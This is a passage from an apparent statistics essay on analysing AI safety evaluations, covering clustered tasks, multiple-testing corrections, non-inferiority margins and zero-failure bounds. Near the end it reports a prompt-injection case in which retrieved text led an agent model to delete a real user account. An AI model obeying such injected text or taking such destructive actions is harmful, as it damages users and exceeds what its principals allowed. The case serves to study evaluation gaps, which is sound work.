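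Llewellyn and colleagues tested two small models on four sets of attacks and found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Correcting for this can change the estimate as well as its uncertainty. On one set of attacks, the correction shrank the gap between the two models' rates from 10 points to 2. Applied to whole tasks, the method would detect dependence between tasks with similar prompts, but it could miss dependence between two honesty tests with very different prompts.

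We group the 13 effects as we did in the discussion of weights (health, deception and scheming, general conduct, and impossible coding by itself). The methods below give very different answers for these groups (own calculations).

| Method | Clusters | 95 per cent interval for the mean | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | none | 2.4 to 9.9 | 0.004 |
| One vote per cluster | 4 | none | 0.125 |
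| Cluster-robust error | 4 | −0.7 to 12.9 | 0.06 |
| Cluster-robust error, coding counted as deception | 3 | 2.9 to 9.4 | 0.015 |
| Resampling whole clusters | 4 | 3.0 to 12.7 | none |

**Sign test on clusters.** The analyst averages the effects in each cluster and applies the sign test to those averages. The clusters must be independent of each other, but the tasks within a cluster may be related in any way. All four clusters favour the treated model, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125. Significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six clusters, and even with eight, all of them must favour the treated model. As with category averages, a cluster of one task can count as much as a cluster of ten.

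**Cluster-robust standard errors.** The ordinary standard error treats deviations from the mean as if they were unrelated. A cluster-robust one first adds them up within each cluster, so that deviations in the same direction accumulate:

SE² = [G/(G − 1)] × (1/N²) × Σ_c [ Σ_{i in c} (d_i − d̄) ]²

Here G is the number of clusters, and the outer sum runs over them. The factor G/(G − 1) corrects for a small number of clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives Miller's version for items within a benchmark, which adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance. This version uses the same idea but omits the small-sample factor.

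The deviations within each group add up to 5.9 points for health, −16.3 for deception, −5.3 for general conduct and 15.7 for coding. The squares of these totals sum to 574, which gives a standard error of 2.1, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary t-test. Most of the loss of significance comes from the t distribution, which has three degrees of freedom instead of 12 because there are only four clusters. The interval therefore extends 3.18 standard errors on each side instead of 2.18.

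The formula allows any pattern of correlation within clusters, but it is reliable only when there are many clusters. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, ignoring clusters understated the standard error by factors of 1.4 to 2.1, but each simulation had 250 clusters. With three or four, a single decision about how to group the tasks can dominate the result. If we group impossible coding with the deception tasks, its large positive deviation cancels their negative ones, and the standard error drops to 0.75. The p-value falls from 0.06 to 0.015, although the new grouping has fewer clusters and the effects are the same. An analyst who sees such a change should report both groupings and rely on neither p-value.

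**Resampling whole clusters.** This method, the cluster bootstrap, replaces formulas with simulation:

1. Draw G clusters at random from the G available, allowing the same one to appear more than once.
2. Keep every task in each cluster drawn, and calculate the mean or any other summary.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Its advantage is that it works for medians, trimmed means and win counts as easily as for means. Desai and colleagues used it to account for dependence among models rather than tasks. They resampled from 31 families of related models, because models from the same family tend to get similar scores.

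Four clusters are too few for the bootstrap. They allow only 256 possible ordered draws, so we can list them all instead of simulating. The interval had to exclude zero because all four cluster averages are positive, so the average of any draw is positive too. If the clusters were independent and equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the treated model one time in 16, and each time the bootstrap would wrongly show a clear gain.

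**Models with correlated effects.** A mixed model describes the dependence explicitly. For task i in cluster c, it might be

d_i = μ + u_c + v_i + e_i

where u_c is the part of the effect that all tasks in the cluster share, v_i is the part specific to the task, and e_i is measurement error. If u_c has variance ω² and v_i has variance ν², two true effects in the same cluster have correlation ω²/(ω² + ν²). The model can also allow for shared errors if the analyst knows which tasks have items in common, and it handles clusters of unequal size.

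In return, it requires more assumptions. This version assumes that all pairs of tasks within a cluster are equally related, and equally so in every cluster. Mandujano Reyes shows that a model of this kind matches the cluster-robust calculation in expectation when those assumptions hold, and suggests comparing the two as a check.

With few clusters, the data contain little information about ω, and the software may estimate it as zero. Mandujano Reyes found this with weakly clustered simulated data, where the fitted model reduced to one without clustering and gave no warning. An estimate of zero from four clusters means only that there are too few data to measure the dependence. A prior distribution for ω avoids the zero estimate but then largely determines the width of the interval.

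When there are fewer than about ten clusters, it is usually most informative to repeat the calculation with several plausible correlations chosen from outside the table, as in the table of p-values above. An analyst with item-level data can estimate the shared errors separately by resampling each reused prompt in every task that contains it. If tasks share a grader, a second grader or a sample of human ratings is more useful than any formula.

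Measuring the links between effects directly would be better still. A developer who trains several models from one starting point, each with a different safety intervention, can test them all on the same tasks and see which effects rise and fall together. OpenAI already has four such models: the main one, one trained on health conversations alone, one trained without health and science, and the one with a generic reward for helpfulness. Four are too few to estimate a correlation, but a few dozen small models might be enough, if small models respond to training the same way large ones do.

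## Testing many tasks and several interventions

The methods so far give one p-value for a whole table, but most readers also want to know which tasks improved. For OpenAI's study, that takes 53 tests. If the two models were equally safe on every task and the tests were independent, an average of 2.7 tasks would be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 93 per cent (own calculations).

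Whether an analyst has to correct for this depends on the claim:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| The treated model does better overall | It has no overall advantage | One test, no correction |
| Some task improved | No task improved | One test of all the p-values together |
| These named tasks improved | One for each task | A correction for the number of tests |
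| At least u of N tasks improved | Fewer than u improved | A partial conjunction test |

An overall test, such as the sign test, needs no correction if the developer chose it before seeing the results, because it produces one p-value, and so one chance of a false positive, however many tasks it covers. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally accurate models answering the same 400 questions. One overall test of whether the models differed gave a false positive 5.2 per cent of the time, but testing all six pairs separately gave at least one false positive 19.2 per cent of the time. The developer does need a correction if they run a sign test, a t-test and a Wilcoxon test and report whichever is significant, or if they go on to name the tasks that improved.

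The claim that at least one task improved is rarely worth making, because it would be true even if the intervention helped on one task and did harm on the other 52.

### Three corrections on one list

Two error rates matter when a developer names the tasks on which an intervention works. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, with the share counted as zero when no results are significant.

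Take eight tasks with the invented p-values below, sorted from the smallest. Each correction compares them with its own thresholds (own calculations).

| Rank i | p-value | Bonferroni: 0.05/8 | Holm: 0.05/(9 − i) | Benjamini–Hochberg: 0.05 × i/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
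| 4 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.044 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without a correction, seven tasks are significant at the 0.05 level.

The **Bonferroni** correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 8 tests, the threshold for each is 0.00625, and two tasks remain significant. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of each test's chance of a false positive, which is at most 8 × 0.00625, or 0.05.

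**Holm** checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here it stops at the fourth, which leaves three significant tasks. The threshold can rise at each step because, until the first false positive, every task already declared significant has a real effect, so fewer remaining tasks could produce one. Holm limits the family-wise error rate just as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer significant tasks, so for p-values there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni.

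With **Benjamini–Hochberg**, we find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, here the sixth, and call that task and every task with a smaller p-value significant. This includes the fifth task, although its p-value of 0.032 is slightly above its own threshold. We can see why if we call every p-value up to 0.035 significant. Eight tasks without any effect would then produce 8 × 0.035 = 0.28 such results on average, which is 4.7 per cent of the six we found. Including the seventh task would raise this share to 5.03 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit.

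If no task has a real effect, every significant result is false and the two error rates are equal. They differ when many effects are real, because Benjamini–Hochberg then allows a few false results among many correct ones.

Software often prints adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. For Holm, it multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by 9 − i, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The fifth, sixth and seventh tasks therefore all get 0.128, which is 4 × 0.032. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reports similar ties in a reanalysis of the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction, all with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Because different p-values can end up with the same adjusted value, adjusted p-values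 are useful for deciding whether a result passes but not for comparing the strength of two results.

Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs of models, not only the eight gaps shown, because an unreported comparison could also have produced a false positive. For the same reason, a developer who tries five training recipes on 53 tasks has run 265 tests, even if the published table shows only the best recipe.

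A correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that a stricter threshold increases the number of items a comparison needs. For the task invented at the start, with a true gain of 5 points, a single test needs about 550 items to reach 80 per cent power, but about 1,200 with a Bonferroni correction for 53 tasks (own calculations).

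### What dependence does to each correction

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests depend on each other, but they are stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. In the extreme case of 53 copies of one task, a threshold of 0.05 would be enough, but Bonferroni would use 0.0009. The overlap was smaller in Mandujano Reyes's simulation, which made six comparisons between pairs of models. Some pairs shared a model, so their tests were correlated. Without correction, they gave at least one false positive 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for six independent tests. Bonferroni reduced the rate to 4.2 per cent, slightly below its target of 5.

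The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, such as one-sided tests on positively correlated normal statistics. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence by dividing each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is 2.7 for eight tasks and 4.6 for 53. On the invented list, only two tasks are significant under the variant, one fewer than under Holm, which gives the stronger guarantee (own calculations). So it is worth checking whether more tasks are significant under Holm before using the variant.

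Even when the guarantee holds, dependence between tests makes it less informative about any one table. Suppose that 53 tests are perfectly correlated and no effect is real. Benjamini–Hochberg would then yield no discoveries 95 per cent of the time and 53 false ones the other 5 per cent. The false discovery rate, which is an average over many such tables, is exactly 5 per cent, but the share of false discoveries in any one table is either zero or 100 per cent.

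Resampling methods measure the dependence instead of assuming the worst. A version of the Westfall–Young method for two models works as follows:

1. For each item, swap the two models' answers with probability one half, and make the same swap in every task that uses the item.
2. Recalculate all N test statistics and record the largest.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and find the value that the largest statistic exceeds only 5 per cent of the time.
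4. Declare a task significant if its actual statistic exceeds that value. Remove the significant tasks and repeat with the rest until no more pass.

When tests overlap, the largest test statistic is less extreme, so the threshold is easier to reach. The Romano–Wolf method works the same way but usually resamples items instead of swapping answers. The benefit can be small. For eight tests whose statistics have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the first threshold rises only from 0.00625 to about 0.008 (own calculation).

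When a claim is about two particular checkpoints, the task results are correlated only through shared measurement error. Tasks with different items and graders share little of it, so resampling will seldom improve much on Holm. None of these corrections accounts for random variation between training runs, because the p-values for the separate tasks don't include it.

### Thirty significant gains out of 53

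We assume that Jagadeesh and colleagues found their 30 significant gains and 3 significant regressions with two-sided tests and the usual 5 per cent target. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then guarantees that if researchers repeatedly tested the same two models with fresh items, false positives would make up at most 5 per cent of the significant results on average. Five per cent of 33 is about 1.7, but this table may contain no false positives or several.

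The guarantee covers all 33 results together, not the gains or the regressions separately. If one or two results are false, they could all be among the three regressions.

The false discovery rate also doesn't measure how likely any single task's result is to be false. With 33 significant results out of 53, a p-value can be as high as 33/53 × 0.05, or 0.031, and still count as significant (own calculation). A result just below that limit is far more likely to be a false positive than one with a p-value of 0.00001, even though both are among the 33. It would therefore be wrong to say that each of the 30 gains has a 95 per cent chance of being real.

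Whether a task's gain counts as significant depends partly on the other tasks in the table. On the invented list, the seventh task has a p-value of 0.044 and just misses its threshold. If the developer added a ninth task with a tiny p-value, that threshold would rise to 8/9 × 0.05, or 0.0444, and the seventh task would pass with no new evidence about it (own calculation). A developer can therefore make doubtful gains significant by adding tasks that the treated model is sure to improve on.

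A false positive strictly requires the two models to be exactly equal on a task, so the more realistic error is getting the direction of the difference wrong. If the models differ at least slightly on every task and the tests are independent, the procedure limits the expected share of such errors to 2.5 per cent. The 30 gains are good evidence that the intervention improved scores on most of those tasks, but some of the true gains could be too small to matter.

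### At least u of N tasks

Sometimes a developer wants to claim that an intervention helps on many tasks without having to name each one. The partial conjunction test does this. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, adapted it from work by Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller to compare language-processing programs on many data sets. If k is the unknown number of tasks with a real improvement, the hypotheses are

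- null hypothesis: k < u
- alternative: k ≥ u

The claim that at least u of N tasks improved means that some task improved when u = 1 and that every task did when u = N. Tran and Leung (2025), in *A Covariate-Adaptive Test for Replicability Across Multiple Studies*, call u = N the most appealing standard but also the one with the least power.

The test sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and asks whether the others could still have arisen by chance. If fewer than u tasks improved, at least N − u + 1 did not, and the hardest case to rule out is that all the real improvements are among the smallest p-values. Writing p_(i) for the i-th smallest, Dror and colleagues give two ways to combine the rest:

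Bonferroni: p(u) = (N − u + 1) × p_(u)

Fisher: p(u) = P( χ² ≥ −2 × [ln p_(u) + … + ln p_(N)] )

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Fisher's version requires independent tests, while Bonferroni's is valid under any dependence. The analyst then increases u from 1 until the combined p-value first exceeds 0.05. The last u that passes is the estimated count. It is really a lower confidence limit, because the probability that it exceeds the true number is at most 5 per cent. The p-values should be one-sided, since otherwise a clear loss would count as an improvement.

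One of Dror and colleagues' applications compares Mate and Redshift, two programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, on seven genres of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, with these p-values: 0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. Only two are below 0.05. To test whether Mate is better on at least five genres, we leave out the four smallest and combine the other three:

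1. The natural logarithms of 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662 add up to −6.45.
2. Multiplying by −2 gives 12.9.
3. With six degrees of freedom, a value this large has a probability of 0.045, so the claim passes.

The probability for at least six genres is 0.083, so that claim fails (own calculations). Fisher's method therefore gives five genres, as Dror and colleagues report, and Bonferroni's gives only one. Fisher's count is higher than the number of individually significant results because seven fairly low p-values would be unlikely if Mate were no better on several genres. Fisher's method does not show which five genres these are. Identifying specific genres requires Holm's method, which finds one. The Bonferroni count always equals the number of tasks that Holm's method declares significant, because both methods compare the same products with 0.05.

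In a second application, two programs classified product reviews as positive or negative in 12 setups. The results were dependent because the setups used only four sets of test reviews, each three times. The newer program was significantly better in 10 setups when Dror and colleagues tested each alone, but the Bonferroni count was 6. Fisher's method would have been unsafe here because of the dependence. In a simulation of 100 tests with no real effects, about two thirds of them correlated, it falsely detected an improvement 23 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Bonferroni.

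For the 13 effects from OpenAI's check on refusals, we again assume a standard error of 3 points each. Seven gains are significant in one-sided tests. With 95 per cent confidence, the treated model is truly better on at least six tasks by Fisher's method and at least five by Bonferroni's (own calculations). The Bonferroni figure is safer, because some tasks may share a grader. Both lower limits are well below the 12 observed wins and the 10.8 true wins we expected from the posterior probabilities, because they include only the wins that the data can establish at that confidence level.

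Near-copies of a task inflate this count, as they do a win count, so Dror and colleagues recommend the method mainly for data sets that differ substantially from one another.

### Comparing several recipes

A developer often has several versions of an intervention, perhaps with different amounts of the new training data. The traditional first step is the Friedman test, which asks whether any of m methods differ. The analyst ranks the methods on each task, from 1 for the worst to m for the best, and averages each method's ranks over the N tasks. If the methods were equally good, every average would be close to (m + 1)/2. The test statistic adds up the squared distances from that value:

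S = 12N/[m(m + 1)] × Σ_j [R̄_j − (m + 1)/2]²

where R̄_j is the average rank of method j. For a reasonable number of tasks, S follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. Like a win count, it doesn't require commensurable scales.

If S is significant, post-hoc tests can show which methods differ. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, compared five classifiers on 30 data sets. S was 39.6, above the critical value of 9.5. They tested all ten pairs with four corrections. They found four differences with Nemenyi's correction (Bonferroni applied to average ranks), five with Holm's, six with Shaffer's, and eight with Bergmann and Hommel's.

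Shaffer's procedure and Bergmann and Hommel's find more differences than Holm's because they use the logical relations between hypotheses. If methods A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so one false hypothesis implies others. With five methods and one established difference, at most six of the other nine pairs can still be equal, so Shaffer's procedure divides 0.05 by six at the second step, where Holm's divides it by nine. Bergmann and Hommel's procedure checks every combination of equalities that could hold together, of which there are 51 for five methods and more than 21,000 for nine.

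Most developers only need to compare each recipe with the baseline. With four recipes, that takes four tests instead of the ten needed to compare all five models with each other, and correcting for fewer tests leaves more power. The developer has to choose the reference model, here the baseline, in advance. García and Herrera warn that repeating the analysis with one reference after another can lose control of the family-wise error rate.

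The usual post-hoc test has a more basic flaw. It compares the average ranks of two methods, and those ranks depend on every other method in the pool. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe a case that could easily occur in safety research, where researchers test a new method together with weakened versions of it. Suppose that a full recipe and a baseline each beat the other on 10 of 20 tasks, and the developer adds three weaker versions of the recipe:

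- Where the baseline wins, it ranks 5 and the full recipe 4, followed by the weaker versions.
- Where the full recipe wins, it ranks 5, the weaker versions take 4, 3 and 2, and the baseline drops to 1.

The full recipe's average rank is 4.5 and the baseline's is 3. The difference of 1.5 exceeds the critical value of 1.4 for ten comparisons, so the recipe is significantly better by this test. But the two have ten wins each, and a sign test gives a p-value of 1 (own calculations).

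The other algorithms in the pool can also hide a real difference between two algorithms. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' simulations, one algorithm was truly better than another on 20 data sets. The sign test detected this 94 per cent of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it less than 5 per cent of the time when the pool included three much stronger algorithms. The problem also occurs with real results. On 54 data sets, the mean-rank test found a significant difference between two versions of the naive Bayes classifier in only seven of the ten possible pools of four algorithms. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for that pair in every pool.

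Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each pair with a sign test or Wilcoxon test, then applying a correction such as Holm's. This is clearly better for safety work, because whether a recipe beats the baseline should not depend on what else the developer trained. The Friedman test is then optional, since Holm's correction already limits the family-wise error rate.

### The score of the winning recipe

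A correction for the number of recipes tried makes the best recipe's p-value valid but does not change its estimated effect, which will usually be too high. Suppose a developer tries ten recipes, each with a true mean gain of 3 points, and random variation in training shifts each measured gain independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the ten will show a gain of 9.2 points on average, but if the developer trained that recipe again, the expected gain would be 3 points.

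Choosing the highest-scoring recipe is still sensible when the recipes differ. If their true gains vary around 3 points with a standard deviation of 3, the winner will have an average measured gain of 10.7 points and an average true gain of 5.8. Choosing it adds 2.8 points over a random recipe, although its measured gain would put the figure at 7.7 (own calculations, assuming normal distributions).

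How much picking the winner inflates a result depends on the claim. A company that releases the winning checkpoint keeps any luck from that training run, so only measurement error inflates the result. With the standard error of 0.3 points from the earlier example, picking the best of ten would add less than half a point (own calculation). If a laboratory wants to use the winning recipe in its next model, both measurement error and luck in the original training run inflate the result, because that luck won't carry over.

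A developer that picks the best of several recipes should choose it with one set of results and report another. To support a claim about the recipe, the developer should retrain it with new seeds and report only the new runs. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new items is enough if the claim is only about that checkpoint. Choosing on half of the tasks and reporting the other half takes less compute than retraining, but any random variation in training that affects all tasks will appear in both halves. In every case, the developer should state how many recipes it tried.

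### Eleven corrections compared

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, including no correction, while building the evalstats software package. The simulations compared every pair among 3 to 20 models or prompts, all tested on the same 15 to 1,000 items. The table gives selected results for continuous scores from 0 to 1. Power here is how often the test found the truly best model or prompt to be significantly different from all the others.

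| Correction | Family-wise error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman with Nemenyi | 1.9% | 36.4% |
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf when there are at least 30 items and Shaffer when there are fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer for pass-or-fail data in which some model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, because Romano–Wolf can then give too many false positives. Westfall–Young was equally powerful but much slower, and its error rate reached 6.9 per cent on pass-or-fail data with 50 items. Friedman with Nemenyi did worst, especially on pass-or-fail data, where its power was 7.8 per cent, compared with at least 21 per cent for the other corrections.

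Benjamini–Hochberg has high power and low error rates in this comparison, but the error rates come from simulations in which no condition differed. In that case the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, so the comparison can't show the extra false positives that Benjamini–Hochberg allows when some differences are real. Arawjo includes the method for reference only.

Apart from Friedman with Nemenyi, the corrections that limit the family-wise error rate differ in power by at most about two points, so which one is used matters much less than whether one is used. The recommendation also applies to several models tested on shared items, which is a different problem from testing one intervention on 53 tasks. With the 53 tasks, Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm, because a difference on one task does not imply a difference on another. Romano–Wolf gains little when the tasks have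 different items. For a table like OpenAI's, Holm is the natural choice if every named task has to be right, and Benjamini–Hochberg if a few errors are acceptable.

### Whether to correct at all

There are reasonable arguments against correcting for the number of tests. A p-value of 0.01 on a deception test summarises the same answers from the same two models whether the developer ran that test alone or with 52 others. Correction also seems to penalise thoroughness, since a developer who runs five tests reaches significance more easily than one who runs 53. And the set of tests to correct for is partly arbitrary, since it could be all the tests in one table, all those in one paper or all those a laboratory ran that year.

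A correction also guards only against false positives. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing in Machine Learning*, found that the usual 0.05 threshold led to the same decisions as their Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test only if a false positive was 19 times as bad as a missed effect. They also describe a Bayesian procedure for comparing several methods that allows more false positives to miss fewer real effects, so it does not control the family-wise error rate.

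For safety, missing a real effect can be worse than reporting a false one. Suppose the intervention makes the model 5 points less safe on the hypothetical task introduced at the start. An uncorrected test would detect this regression 67 per cent of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 53 tasks, meant to prevent exaggerated claims of improvement, would reduce that to 18 per cent (own calculation).

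The argument about evidence holds for a task that someone picked in advance. For example, a hospital that cares about medical advice can use the uncorrected interval for that task. But the argument fails for a task that attracts attention because of its small p-value. Among 53 independent tasks with no effect, the smallest p-value would be below 0.01 about 41 per cent of the time (own calculation), so readers need to know how many tasks were searched. Partial pooling addresses part of this problem by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but it requires a model of how effects vary across tasks.

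A developer who names the tasks that improved should therefore correct for all the tests it ran. It should treat losses as warnings without any correction, then check each one on new items. With 53 tasks and no real effects, the uncorrected tests for losses would produce about 1.3 false alarms on average (own calculation), few enough to be worth checking in order to catch regressions that a correction would hide.

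## Showing that no task got worse

A developer who checks every apparent loss will still miss the losses that the tests were too weak to detect. If ten tasks with 100 items each really got 5 points worse, uncorrected tests would flag about two (own calculation, for tasks like the one invented at the start), and the other eight would count as "no significant regression". In OpenAI's study, Jagadeesh and colleagues report no evidence that their training reduced the model's capabilities. The treated model scored 1.2 points higher than the baseline on instruction following, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −3.5 to 5.9, so the result is compatible with a loss of up to 3.5 points.

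Undetected losses are a serious concern because safety training can backfire. The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) calls such training "non-monotone", meaning that more of it can leave a model less safe. Its main example is a model that researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, and that rejected over 90 per cent of attacks on a standard benchmark. The model then worked as an agent with a tool for deleting user accounts, and text it retrieved asked it to demonstrate the tool on a real account. It deleted the account in 78 per cent of such attacks, whereas the original model refused. Li and Zhao's explanation is that the training taught the model to recognise the usual wording of attacks, which this request lacked. A developer who had looked only at the benchmark would have reported a clear success. Li and Zhao chose their cases to support a position,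 so the cases don't show how often safety training backfires.

### The non-inferiority test

To show that a task did not get worse, the developer has to reverse the usual test and treat harm as the hypothesis to disprove. The non-inferiority margin, Δ, is the smallest loss that would be unacceptable on the task. If d is the true effect, the hypotheses are

- null hypothesis: d ≤ −Δ
- alternative: d > −Δ

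The treated model passes if the estimated effect minus 1.645 standard errors is above −Δ. A model whose true loss is exactly Δ then has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Drug regulators usually require the whole two-sided 95 per cent interval to lie above −Δ, which reduces that chance to 2.5 per cent. Under either rule, a weak test now makes the model less likely to pass, because a wide interval is more likely to extend below −Δ.

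The treated model scored higher on all four of OpenAI's capability benchmarks. With a margin of 3 points, it passes the regulators' rule on three of them and fails on instruction following, where the interval extends to −3.5. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the opposite case, a drug that is significantly worse than its comparator but still within the margin. A model that lost 1 point with a standard error of 0.4 would be in that position if the margin were 2 points.

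The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires researchers to fix the margin in advance and, for safety outcomes, to justify it as an acceptable increase in risk. They may not choose a margin merely because a trial of feasible size could meet it, or widen it because they expect the treatment to have other advantages. The same principles apply to AI. Each task needs its own margin, because a loss of 5 points may be tolerable on a test of unnecessary clarifying questions but intolerable on a test of help with weapons.

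A test that can't distinguish good models from bad ones is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary comparison. As the European Medicines Agency points out, such a test makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. In OpenAI's check on refusals, the baseline scored only 0.050 on deceptive tool use. The treated model could not have lost more than 5 points, so meeting a 5-point margin on that task would be very weak evidence that the model got no worse. Drug researchers can add a placebo group to check that a trial can detect a difference. An AI developer could similarly test a third model known to be less safe. If the task doesn't separate that model from the baseline, it can't support a claim that the treated model is no worse.

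### Requiring every task to pass

To claim that all 53 tasks are within their margins, the developer doesn't need to correct for running 53 tests. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) gives the example of upholstery fabric that has to meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and resistance to fire. The buyer tests each property at the 5 per cent level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The risk of accepting substandard fabric is then at most 5 per cent.

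If the claim is false, at least one task got worse by its margin or more. The developer makes the false claim only if every task passes, including that one, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This holds however the tasks depend on each other. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because the null hypothesis is a union (task 1 is too much worse, or task 2 is, and so on) and the claim is an intersection (task 1 is within its margin, and task 2 is, and so on). No correction for multiple testing is needed, because a false positive on a single task is not enough to produce an error unless it is the only unacceptable task; every unacceptable task must pass at once. Berger shows that the risk is highest, at 5 per cent, when one property just misses its standard and the others are very good. With three independent tasks exactly at their margins and the rest very good,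 the risk would be about 1 in 8,000 (own calculation).

This test is hard to pass. For the 13 effects from the check on refusals, we again assume a standard error of 3 points each, and set every margin at 5 points. Twelve tasks pass, but chain-of-thought deception does not, because its lower limit is −5.2 even though the loss was only 0.3 points. The overall claim therefore fails, since it requires every task to pass. With margins of 2 points, only seven tasks pass (own calculations).

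If the tests are independent and each has 95 per cent power, a harmless intervention passes on all 53 tasks with probability 0.95^53, or about 7 per cent. The probability is higher for an intervention that helps on most tasks, because tasks with large true gains are almost certain to pass. But even if only 20 of the tasks had 95 per cent power and the rest were certain to pass, the probability of passing on all 53 would be 36 per cent.

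Adding items to each task can solve the problem, but it can take many more of them. If both models score 0.75 on a task, with a correlation of 0.5 between their answers and a margin of 5 points, a single test needs about 460 items for 80 per cent power. For an 80 per cent chance that 53 such tasks all pass, each task needs about 1,370 items, or about 8,600 if the margin is 2 points (own calculations).

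These item counts apply to a claim about two checkpoints. For a claim about the training method, the standard error for one task after one run was 5.4 points, based on the invented standard deviations used earlier. The developer would then need to measure a gain of almost 4 points on a task to rule out a loss of 5 (own calculation).

### When no failures occur

The most serious failures are often so rare that a test finds none. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

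(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With 300 trials and no failures, the limit is 1 per cent. A model that failed at that rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million such situations, so 300 trials without a failure give little reassurance when a failure would be catastrophic.

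If neither model fails in 300 trials, the estimated effect and its usual standard error are both zero. This makes the result look perfectly precise, but each model's failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent. Since the baseline's rate can't be negative, the treated model's rate can exceed it by at most 1 point, and the treated model passes if the allowed margin is larger than that. But the ratio between the two rates is almost unconstrained. If the treated model failed once in 200 trials and the baseline once in 20,000, there would still be about a 22 per cent chance that neither failed in 300 trials. Ruling out an increase of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials of the treated model without a failure (own calculations).

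A clean result is stronger evidence of improvement the more common the failure was. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test in which none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer. That result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05 per cent as if it is 0.1 per cent. For rarer harms, a harder test is more useful than a longer one. Kaur imagines an attack procedure that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt by that procedure would be as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts would be that its harm rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

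A low rate per attempt may also not be reassuring when an agent can try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study dangerous tasks that have several steps. Suppose a task has four steps and an agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, we can conclude with 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1 per cent. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, we can conclude this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the test, which the test can't check.

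OpenAI's treated model scored a perfect 1.000 on emotional reliance, but the paper doesn't give the number of items. If each item is passed or failed, the true failure rate could be nearly 6 per cent with 50 items, or 0.3 per cent with 1,000 (own calculations).

### The three regressions in OpenAI's study

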